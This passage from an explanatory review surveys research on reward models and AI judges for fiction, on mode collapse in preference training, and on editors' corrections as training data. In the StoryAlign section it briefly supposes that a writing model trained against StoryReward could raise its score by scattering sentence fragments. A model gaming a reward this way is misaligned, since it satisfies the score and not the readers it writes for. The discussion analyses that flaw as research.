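*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moved to stories of about 3,000 words and a harder task. A reward model has to pick the best of four stories written for the same prompt, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Of the 1,133 sets of stories, 509 have one story by a person and three by AI models. The researchers assumed that the human story was best, asked annotators only to confirm it, and dropped 91 sets where the annotators were unsure. In the other 624 sets, all four stories are by AI models. Four AI judges ranked these stories, and human annotators checked the ranking or, where the AI judges disagreed strongly, made their own.

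GPT-4o scored highest among existing models, at 66.3%. Several dedicated reward models scored below 25%, including one that Chakrabarty and his co-authors had trained on professional editors' corrections (24.0%). Existing models did much worse on the sets that included a human story, because they tended to score the machine-written stories higher. Training a writing model on such a reward would push it away from human storytelling.

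The researchers then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on roughly 100,000 pairs, and it reached 75.0%. Very few of those pairs came from readers' behaviour:

- About 6,000 compared two human stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and counted the one with more readers as better.
- About 30,000 set a human story against an AI rewrite meant to damage it, for example by changing the ending.
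- About 10,000 compared two AI stories, one of them written by a model that had seen how the human author continued.
- In the rest, an AI judge chose between two AI stories, or the story from the larger model counted as better.

When the team replaced the readership pairs with machine-made ones, accuracy fell by only about one point, to 73.9%. Replacing the damaged rewrites lowered it by five points. In the amount used here, readers' choices contributed little, and most of what StoryReward learned came from assumptions the researchers had built into the pairs.

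One of those assumptions had already failed in an early version, which treated the human author's text as the winner and an AI continuation as the loser. The resulting reward model scored below 30% on the benchmark. Xia and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise human prose by surface features instead of judging the story, so they switched to AI stories written with a human example in view.

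The final model may still rely on a milder version of the shortcut. The stories it picks mix very short and very long sentences more than the benchmark's preferred stories do (by about 12% on the team's measure), and the gap is slightly larger when it picks wrongly. A writing model trained against this reward might learn to raise its score by scattering fragments among long sentences.

Nobody trained a writing model with StoryReward, but the researchers did use it to choose between drafts. A version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked the 16 stories, and a senior annotator settled any differences. Each reward model then picked one story per premise. In head-to-head comparisons, StoryReward's pick ranked below a rival's in fewer than 30% of cases. The project's annotators were English majors with bachelor's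 degrees, so they had some literary training, though they weren't professional writers. Choosing between drafts also can't produce a story better than the best one the model has already written.

### Training a writer on screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) went further and used a reward model to train the writing model itself. The model had to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in each of more than 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons.

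The researchers wanted a generative reward model, so they needed explanations to train it on. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair twice, once with the stories in each order, and explain its verdicts. They kept the explanation only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third of the total, which suggests that even a strong AI judge's taste is far from a screenwriter's. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate these explanations. Next, the model practised on the remaining pairs, along with others on which several AI judges had agreed, and received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers carried extra weight.

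Screenwriters labelled 500 new pairs, and this model agreed with them 68.3% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 62.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size 54.1%.

Writing out reasons helped here but hurt on LitBench. The amount of data may partly explain the difference. Fein and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to more than 40,000 human choices, while Li and colleagues had about a tenth as many. That is only about twice the minimum in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so learning from a stronger model's account of what makes a story work may help. The practice stage also rewarded explanations that led to the right verdict, while the LitBench model had only learned to copy explanations. That stage added 5.2 points, but the model already beat the Bradley-Terry version before it.

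To build the writing model, the team took a 72-billion-parameter model that had been trained on a further 30 billion tokens of story-related text and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 passages from published novels. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several continuations of the same story, and the program chose one at random as a reference. Each of the others earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if it didn't.

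Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

| The trained writer against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained by standard reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The win over Gemini partly reflects the extra reading and the passages from novels. A comparison with a second writer better isolates the effect of the reward model. The researchers trained this writer with exactly the same method but used the weaker Bradley-Terry reward model, and annotators preferred the original writer 62.7% of the time. So the reward model that was closer to the screenwriters' choices produced stories that people liked more.

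The strength of that result as evidence of literary quality depends on who those people were. Li and colleagues specify that screenwriters labelled the 500 test pairs, but they describe the judges of the finished stories only as annotators. If these were ordinary readers, the result would show that a reward based on professional taste can produce stories the public likes, which is useful but a different claim. The passages from novels were also at most 2,000 characters long, and the outline had already settled what would happen, so the writer only had to handle dialogue, pace and character within a scene.

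### Who votes, and how long they read

The same question arises with public rankings of AI models, the best-known attempts to measure good writing by comparison. On LMArena, visitors put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Anyone can vote without reading either answer to the end. Surge AI, a company that sells expert judgements and other training data to AI developers, says that these users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison. It says this rewards confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrasing, while coherence and restraint take longer to notice. One of its examples of incoherence is a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair.

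This description of LMArena comes from a competitor, which offers no measurements of reading time to support it. But it fits other evidence that casual readers and experts want different things. Lay and expert readers disagreed about imitations of well-known authors, and the non-experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study preferred machine stories that the experts marked down. Those stories were no more than five sentences long, though, so haste can't have been the only reason for the disagreement, and a gap might remain even if the same public read more slowly.

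Other rankings don't use human readers. In the programmer Lech Mazur's benchmark, each model writes 500 stories of 400–500 words. Every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. According to *Lech Mazur Writing*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, seven AI judges answered 16 questions about each story in the original version. The final score was the average of their ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

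Epoch stopped updating its record of the benchmark after the results of 8 August 2025, which covered 50 models, and now labels it "Flawed". Later versions have AI judges compare stories in pairs instead. The resulting ratings are relative, so adding a model to the pool can change the others' ratings even if their stories stay the same. Epoch therefore can't combine the new ratings with the old scores to track progress over time. Neither the old scores nor the new ratings show whether human readers would agree with the judges.

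Some evidence on that comes from EQ-Bench, another ranking that relies on an AI judge. Surge AI reports that this judge, a version of Claude 3.7, agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a story about leaving school for college in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used four metaphors in its first five sentences, including one that compared time to a hound circling a tree. Several professional writers all preferred a plainer story by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but the AI judge preferred Kimi's on nearly every criterion, including the avoidance of clichés. A single case proves little, and Surge chose it, but a model trained on that judge's scores could learn to overuse metaphors.

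Surge's alternative is Hemingway-bench. Its judges are screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copy editors and other experienced writers, who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. They rate each answer overall and on eight qualities, such as coherence, creativity and humour, and explain their choice. They had made more than 5,000 comparisons when Surge described the method, about as many as the screenwriters made for Alibaba. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that paid experts notice what crowds and AI judges miss, but it publishes some of the stories with the judges' explanations, so readers can check those verdicts.

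Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* listed 35 entries on 10 August 2026. These were the top seven:

| Place | Model | Rating | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1118 | 1097–1139 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1075 | 1053–1097 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1069 | 1053–1085 |
| 4= | Kimi K3 | 1066 | 1044–1088 |
| 4= | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1066 | 1048–1084 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 | 1040–1082 |
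| 7 | Claude Opus 5 | 1055 | 1032–1079 |

Only the leader is clearly ahead; the ranges for the next 13 entries all overlap, so their order means little. The list also omits models released since August. The rankings have changed a good deal since the first results that Surge described, when Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 held the top three places. By August, those models had fallen to ninth, eighth and seventeenth.

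If these ratings follow the Elo scale used in chess, which is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, the 103-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 means that professional writers would choose the newer model's answer about 64% of the time. That would be clear progress, but some of it may be outside fiction, because the overall rating also covers business documents and everyday messages.

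## Why assistant training makes stories sound alike

The machine-written stories in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study resembled one another, perhaps partly because of how companies train assistants. OpenAI's general-purpose models are a useful example because the company has publicly discussed both the faults and the successes of their prose.

### One story about grief

On 11 March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X a 1,172-word story that a new model had written when asked for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". According to The Week (2025), Altman said it was the first time AI writing had really struck him. *The Guardian* published the story the next day as "A Machine-Shaped Hand" and linked to a response by the novelist Jeanette Winterson, who called the story beautiful and moving. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Literature Is Not a Vibe* dismisses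 her case as unconvincing.

Other writers disagreed just as sharply. The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) relays several reactions from *The Guardian*. Kamila Shamsie said that she would never have suspected AI if a master's student had handed her the story, and that she was enjoying it by the third sentence. Nick Harkaway saw an "elegant emptiness". David Baddiel called the story clever but thought much of it was sound without sense, citing the phrase "democracy of ghosts". eWeek points out that Vladimir Nabokov had used that phrase in his 1957 novel *Pnin*. Tracy Chevalier blamed the prompt, saying that a request for metafiction invites navel-gazing. Santiago Cortes, in *Sam Altman’s AI Short Story, Reviewed*, complained that the story was desperate to be liked. Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* argues that nobody would have cared about it if a literary magazine had published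 it under a human name.

All these readers knew that a machine had written the story, which could have raised or lowered their opinion of it. Altman also chose the story. In his announcement, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *They Took MY Job?*, he doesn't say how OpenAI trained the model or how many other stories it had produced. Shamsie's praise is the most useful evidence because she compared the story with her students' work, but she was judging only one story, so her praise can't show whether a second request would have produced a different story or much the same one.

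### Style as one aim among many

At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes neglects one thing while working on another. He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

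Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay explains why this kind of neglect is likely to recur. Preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims. The more rewards a company adds, the harder it is for any one of them to stand out. Developers are less likely to optimise style because it is hard to measure. The people who compare answers often earn a fixed sum per comparison, which gives them a reason to pass over writing that takes longer to absorb. Companies also train assistants to be neutral on sensitive subjects, although Lambert thinks the best writing has a clear opinion. Training for honesty can similarly conflict with writing fiction.

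The averaging that Lambert complains about adds to the problem. Suppose a third of users love dry humour, a third love lyrical description and a third love short, blunt sentences, and each group dislikes the other two styles. A model that must use one style for all of them may do best with a fourth that no group loves or dislikes.

Lambert argues mainly from his experience of training models. He reports that many people working on Olmo, the model family he helps build, prefer versions that score lower on LMArena and similar rankings. His other example is GPT-4.5. He says it was lightly fine-tuned and wrote slightly better prose, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and uneconomic. Its better prose fits his view that post-training suppresses voice. But GPT-4.5 was also very large, and Lambert finds that the occasional great sentence comes mostly from large models, so its size may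 explain its prose as much as its light training does.

Competing aims can explain why a company neglects prose, but they don't explain why the stories sound alike, since a neglected style could still vary from one story to the next.

### How a slight preference for the familiar grows

Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a set. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to the people who judge the answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. If judges share this tendency even slightly, their scores have two parts:

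score = merit + α × log P₀

Here P₀ is the probability the model assigned to the text before preference training, used as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

Let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps a model from drifting during preference training. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each text's old probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the score includes the bias, part of that multiplier is exp((α/β) × log P₀), which equals P₀ raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the P₀ that was already there gives

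new probability ∝ P₀^γ × exp(merit/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any bias towards the familiar therefore makes the exponent γ greater than 1. Suppose a model can open a story about grief in three equally good ways, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3:

| Opening | Before | Cubed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty chair at breakfast | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| An unopened letter | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
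| A quarrel over parking at the funeral | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The chance that two stories will open the same way rises from 38% to 64%. The quarrel can still win, but to become even as likely as the empty chair, it needs a lead in merit of 2.75β, compared with 0.92β if the judges had no bias.

Judges' bias toward familiar answers matters most when many answers are about equally good, as they often are in fiction. With a factual question, the difference in quality between right and wrong answers usually outweighs familiarity. A better reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would only learn the judges' bias more accurately. More votes wouldn't solve it either, because averaging preserves any preference that readers share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also notes that these effects persist as preference data grow.

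Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal marks for correctness, they found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using one model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both with a margin of 0.07.

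This is good evidence that judges lean towards typical text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical answers may also have been clearer, which would be a sound reason to prefer them. The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they are based on probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text, and β varies between training runs. The exponent of 3 is only an illustration, and this test isn't enough to work out the true figure for a commercial model.

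Comparisons between stages of training also suggest that preference training makes a model's output less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on chosen examples preserved variety and preference training then reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, though these are factual questions, so a single meaning may often have been correct. For fiction, the paper gives the example of characters' names. Google's Gemma repeatedly uses "Elara", and other models repeatedly use "Elias". Fine-tuning alone doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some fine-tuned models were more varied than the texts they were meant to match.

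### A reward for goblins

A preference for the familiar doesn't explain some of the odder shared habits. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more and "gremlin" 52% more, mostly in metaphors. The increase continued with later models. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and it mentioned goblins mostly when using one called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they came up nearly 80 times as often in Nerdy replies as in others. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs that mentioned them higher.

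OpenAI had applied this reward only alongside the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also became more common without them, and by nearly the same proportion. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its outputs then became examples for later fine-tuning, which made the habit more general. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

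OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins.

This is the company's account of its own data, and it concerns chat rather than fiction, but it adds to the theory of familiarity. A reward can spread an eccentric habit as easily as a cliché if it consistently favours the habit. Long training against a single score can also narrow a model's stories, even if the score stands for an expert's judgement. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) lists flawed rewards and training on machine-written text among the proposed causes of mode collapse, and the goblin habit depended on both. The goblins were easy to find because anyone can search for a word, but a habit of ending stories on a hopeful sunrise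 would be much harder to count.

### How alike the answers are

The largest measurement of sameness comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that had no single right answer and chose 100 for a close comparison. Each of 25 models answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. The researchers then compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

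In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave identical answers. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases.

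Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer. Reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when overall quality was similar. This is the result to expect if Lambert is right about averaging.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison. Two product descriptions for the same phone case will share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even if the ideas differ. When Schaeffer's team compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. But neither team collected human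 answers to the same requests, and people may repeat one another more than expected.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described the answers as falling into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many answers contained several metaphors, and among those with only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, which makes it a less typical example. But answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied than the two groups they rejected.

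These answers were mostly short, and stories can share much of their wording yet differ in plot or structure. *StoryScope* (2026) therefore set style aside and looked at narrative choices, such as how much characters drive events and whether the story is told out of order. It generated 51,336 machine stories, about five for each of 10,272 prompts, and described each story with 304 features. A classifier using only these features scored 93.2% at separating human from machine stories, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The machine stories clustered in one region of the feature space, while the human stories were more spread out.

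The clustering is more relevant than the high score, because the score shows that machine stories are recognisable, not that they are alike. But the clustering depends on a program's analysis of each story. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) warns that automated measures may miss distinctions readers would notice, and that the features grouped under perspective don't fully capture who tells a story and from whose point of view. A prompt can also determine some features. If it asks for a story told in flashback, every story will be out of order.

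### Atmosphere instead of action

Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, studied setting in much longer stories. They gave four models the opening sentence and genre of 1,000 English and 1,000 German works of fiction, mostly novels and novellas. Each model continued every opening for four chapters, with stories averaging 6,500 to 9,400 words depending on the model. A trained classifier sorted every sentence by how it used the setting. In "action space", characters move through a place and use the things in it. In "perceived space", the text evokes a place through smells, light and mood. The classifier agreed with human labels almost as well as two human annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.73 in both cases).

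In the first 15 sentences, about 19% of human-written sentences were atmospheric. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's model in the study, the share was about 47% in English and 38% in German. Frank Norris's *McTeague* (1899), for example, opens with the hero eating a heavy Sunday dinner, collecting a pitcher of beer on the way back to his office and falling asleep in his chair. GPT-4.1's continuation from the same first sentence keeps him at the table, turning a fork over in his hands, and describes a sullen sky and the smell of old oilcloth.

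All four models wrote too many atmospheric sentences in every part of the English stories. Three also wrote too little action, while GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the human level. In German, only GPT-4.1 remained clearly more atmospheric than the human authors, and Meta's Llama 3.3 fell below them for most of the story. The mix of settings also differed enough between models that it could be used to identify, well above chance, which model had written a story.

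Part of the gap could come from how the study compared the texts. The English novels date from 1800 to 1920, although the researchers found no steady trend within that period. Sentence length may also matter, because the classifier gives each sentence only one label. In English, human sentences averaged 25 words and the models' averaged 11 to 17, so a long human sentence that describes both a smell and a walk across the room may count only as action. The models also wrote each chapter in response to a separate request, which may have added some atmosphere, since it rose at the start of every chapter. But it was already too high in the first chapter.

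Rohrbacher and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded atmospheric prose during post-training, which would be another case of training amplifying a small preference. They present this only as a plausible explanation and didn't compare models before and after post-training. They also cite a study in which readers found AI stories more absorbing than human ones. Atmosphere may be part of the appeal, but no one has yet varied it alone and asked readers what they think.

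### Asking for five stories instead of one

If preference training hides a model's variety without destroying it, a different request might bring it back. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which means asking a model for five responses and a probability for each. To get less obvious responses, the request can also require each probability to be below 0.10. They reason that a request for one story produces the most typical story, while a request for a spread of stories produces a typical spread. When they asked directly for the name of a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. When they asked for states with probabilities, the distribution of answers came close to matching how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

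In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did, and raised human evaluators' scores by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more. The method recovered 66.8% of the variety that a model had before post-training, so most of that variety had survived.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They argue that this works because the model already gives unusual answers occasionally. Changing how a model picks each token seems to help less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the range of allowed tokens to the model's confidence, and 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is evidence against min-p but is little evidence about prompting.

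Later tests of Verbalized Sampling have been less favourable:

- *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for a list of all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them with a plain request for up to 100 and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. So the list may matter more than the probabilities.
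- *Creative Priming* (2026) found that it produced more variety than a rival method but lowered judged quality on both GPT models in the test, from 89.7 to 85.2 in the case of GPT-5.4. Combining the two methods gave the best balance of variety and quality.
- *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that without an instruction about length, the "stories" were single sentences. The researchers had to ask for 400 words, as Zhang and colleagues had done.

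The last problem is the most serious for long fiction. A model can fit five jokes into one reply, but five novels would run to 450,000 words. A writer could instead ask for five premises or five versions of the next scene, which would probably help. But someone would then have to choose between them hundreds of times in a book, and an AI judge with the usual preference for familiar writing might pick the most familiar option every time.

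Lambert considers going back to models without post-training, which many people think write better. He agrees that their style is less narrow but finds them too unreliable to be great writers. He expects that someone will eventually pay for a model built only for writing, with its post-training redone from scratch.

Researchers have begun to change that training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that selects good but rare answers as the preferred examples in preference training, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Either could counteract the bias towards the familiar. But a rare sentence isn't necessarily good, so both methods still depend on a judge who can tell an original sentence from a clumsy one.

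## Learning from professional editors' corrections

A model can learn more from an editor's correction to a sentence than from a reader's vote for a story. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers who had a master's degree in creative writing or were studying for one, and had them edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. The writers made 8,035 corrections, about eight per paragraph, and the researchers published the results as a collection called LAMP.

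### Seven common faults

The researchers took published paragraphs, mostly fiction from *The New Yorker*, and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction to get realistic assignments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 each answered roughly a third of the instructions, in paragraphs averaging 205 words. The researchers prompted the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to aim for subtext, so the remaining faults were ones a simple request doesn't prevent.

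The list of faults came from a pilot study. Eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words, which produced 50 labels. Two of the researchers merged these into seven categories, keeping a category only if at least four of the eight writers had contributed to it. The 18 editors then had to choose a category for every correction, and they needed "Other" only 10 times. Four categories accounted for most of the corrections:

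| Fault | Share of corrections | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "Seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Run-on sentences and missing transitions |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | Telling readers what they can already infer |
| Cliché | 17% | Worn-out images and comparisons |

Purple prose (overly ornate writing), a lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense made up the remaining 17%. The proportions were similar for all three models. The editors, who didn't know which model had written what, rated the three about equally.

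### What an edit adds to a vote

Suppose a model's story about the two brothers contains this sentence: "Owen handed over the keys to the boat, feeling the weight of everything his father had left unsaid." An editor might mark the second half as unnecessary exposition and write: "Owen handed over the keys to the boat but kept the cork float." (Both sentences are invented.)

A vote between two stories about the boat would show only which one a reader preferred. The stories would differ in hundreds of ways, and the vote wouldn't show which difference mattered. Both might also be bad, and preference training usually doesn't let judges reject both. In the edit, the editor shows where the fault is, names it and supplies a better version. The rest of the paragraph stays the same, so the editor chose every difference between the two versions.

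Editors' corrections cost more to collect than Reddit votes. The editors earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, or $4 and about seven minutes per paragraph.

The edits would be of little use if other professionals didn't see them as improvements, so 12 of the editors ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs they hadn't worked on. They placed the version edited by a fellow writer first 65% of the time and the model's original last 60% of the time. The third version, which the model revised itself after seeing examples of the editors' work, usually came between the other two.

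Editors agreed less about individual faults. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 corrections per paragraph and the others made about six. On average, about 57% of the text one editor marked overlapped with another's markings, or 23% when the category also had to match. For example, one editor called a comparison between some numbers and "an unsolvable riddle" a cliché, while another called it unnecessary exposition, and both descriptions are reasonable. Pairs of texts from before and after editing are therefore better evidence than the labels on the corrections.

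### Turning corrections into a reward

Chakrabarty and colleagues used the LAMP pairs to train reward models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. This later paper counts 1,282 pairs in the collection and used 1,000 of them for training. Each pair provided two kinds of example:

- **Comparisons.** The reward model sees both versions and has to pick the edited one. Each pair appears twice, once in each order.
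- **Scores.** The reward model sees one version and has to predict the mark out of 10 that the editor gave it. Editors used the scale very differently (one gave the original paragraphs a median of 7, another a median of 2), so the researchers adjusted the marks to a common scale.

The editors marked their own finished work, which may have made the second mark too generous. The comparisons don't have this problem.

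The best reward model was trained on both kinds of example, without written explanations. It was based on ModernBERT-Large, a smaller model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and its 74.3% accuracy beat every version based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations for Llama, using examples from two professional writers as a guide, and these raised accuracy from 57.6% to 70.2% in a version trained on comparisons.

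The model's scores also reflected small improvements. When the researchers applied an editor's corrections to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each correction, although the model's training data included no half-edited paragraphs.

### The Writing Quality benchmark

The 74.3% comes from the Writing Quality benchmark, which combines comparisons from five sources. The table shows the percentage of comparisons from each source in which a judge picked the text the benchmark counts as better. The last column is for Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that isn't meant to judge quality.

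| Source | Texts compared | Comparisons | Reward model | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Award-winning authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP | AI paragraphs, with and without editing | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and student imitations | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
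| LMArena | AI answers compared by visitors | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues class every source except LMArena as expert judgement. But no expert compared the texts in Synthetic Mirror or Style Mimic. The researchers assumed that the award-winning author's paragraph was better.

Pangram does not assess quality, yet its average of 65.0% is slightly higher than o3's, because recognising machine prose is enough to do well on Synthetic Mirror. A high average is therefore not proof that a model can judge quality. The reward model benefits from Synthetic Mirror in the same way, and without it, its lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. Without the LAMP comparisons as well, which come from the same collection as the reward model's training data, o3 leads by 71% to 66%. On the LMArena comparisons, the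 reward model did no better than chance. So it learned from editors' corrections to recognise the faults that editors remove from machine prose, but there is much less evidence that it learned literary judgement in general.

### AI judges and a Nobel laureate

GPT-4o's 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror is the most striking number in the table. Chakrabarty and colleagues introduce the problem with a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. She describes her resentment after a dinner at a smart restaurant in Tours, where the staff treated her party with contempt. In the AI version, the narrator explains that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". An AI judge preferred that version and praised its emotional depth. The quoted line looks very much like what the LAMP editors cut as unnecessary exposition.

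Synthetic Mirror tests this preference more widely, using 280 paragraphs from stories in *The New Yorker* by authors such as Ernaux, Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each imitated every paragraph from a summary and notes on its style. GPT-4o preferred the imitation to the original 92.5% of the time. Claude wrote half the imitations, so GPT-4o wasn't only favouring its own work. Even if every vote for an original came from Claude's half, GPT-4o would still have preferred Claude's version 85% of the time.

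The comparison is a little unfair to the human writers, because a paragraph from the middle of a story relies on what came before it, while the models wrote theirs to stand alone. Some of the originals may be less satisfying in isolation, and no panel of readers checked. But it is hard to believe that this is true of nine in ten paragraphs by writers this good.

Not all AI judges prefer the imitation. OpenAI's o1 chose the human author 25.8% of the time and its successor o3 67.7%, so the bias may be weakening in newer models. Skywork, a reward model built for general assistance, chose the human author 90.3% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o with five worked examples raised its score to 39.5%, but it still preferred the imitation in most cases.

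### Choosing the best of twenty revisions

Xia and colleagues used their reward model to choose between finished drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues used theirs to choose between revisions of one draft, in three steps:

1. A model fine-tuned on the editors' corrections lists the faulty passages in the draft, names each fault, proposes a replacement and puts the replacements into the text.
2. It does this 20 times, which gives 20 different revisions.
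3. The reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Nine professional writers tested the system on 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama, covering fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, three of the writers ranked the original, the highest-scoring revision and a revision picked at random from those that had scored at least as well as the original. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the original 2.26. Most of the improvement came from choosing the highest-scoring revision, since the random revision ranked only slightly better than the original.

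The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time overall and 72.2% when its scores were more than one point apart. The paper's summary presents these figures as a preference for the selected text, but they cover all pairs of ranked texts. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% when they were more than three points apart. The reward model is thus much more reliable for rejecting a bad revision than for choosing between two good ones.

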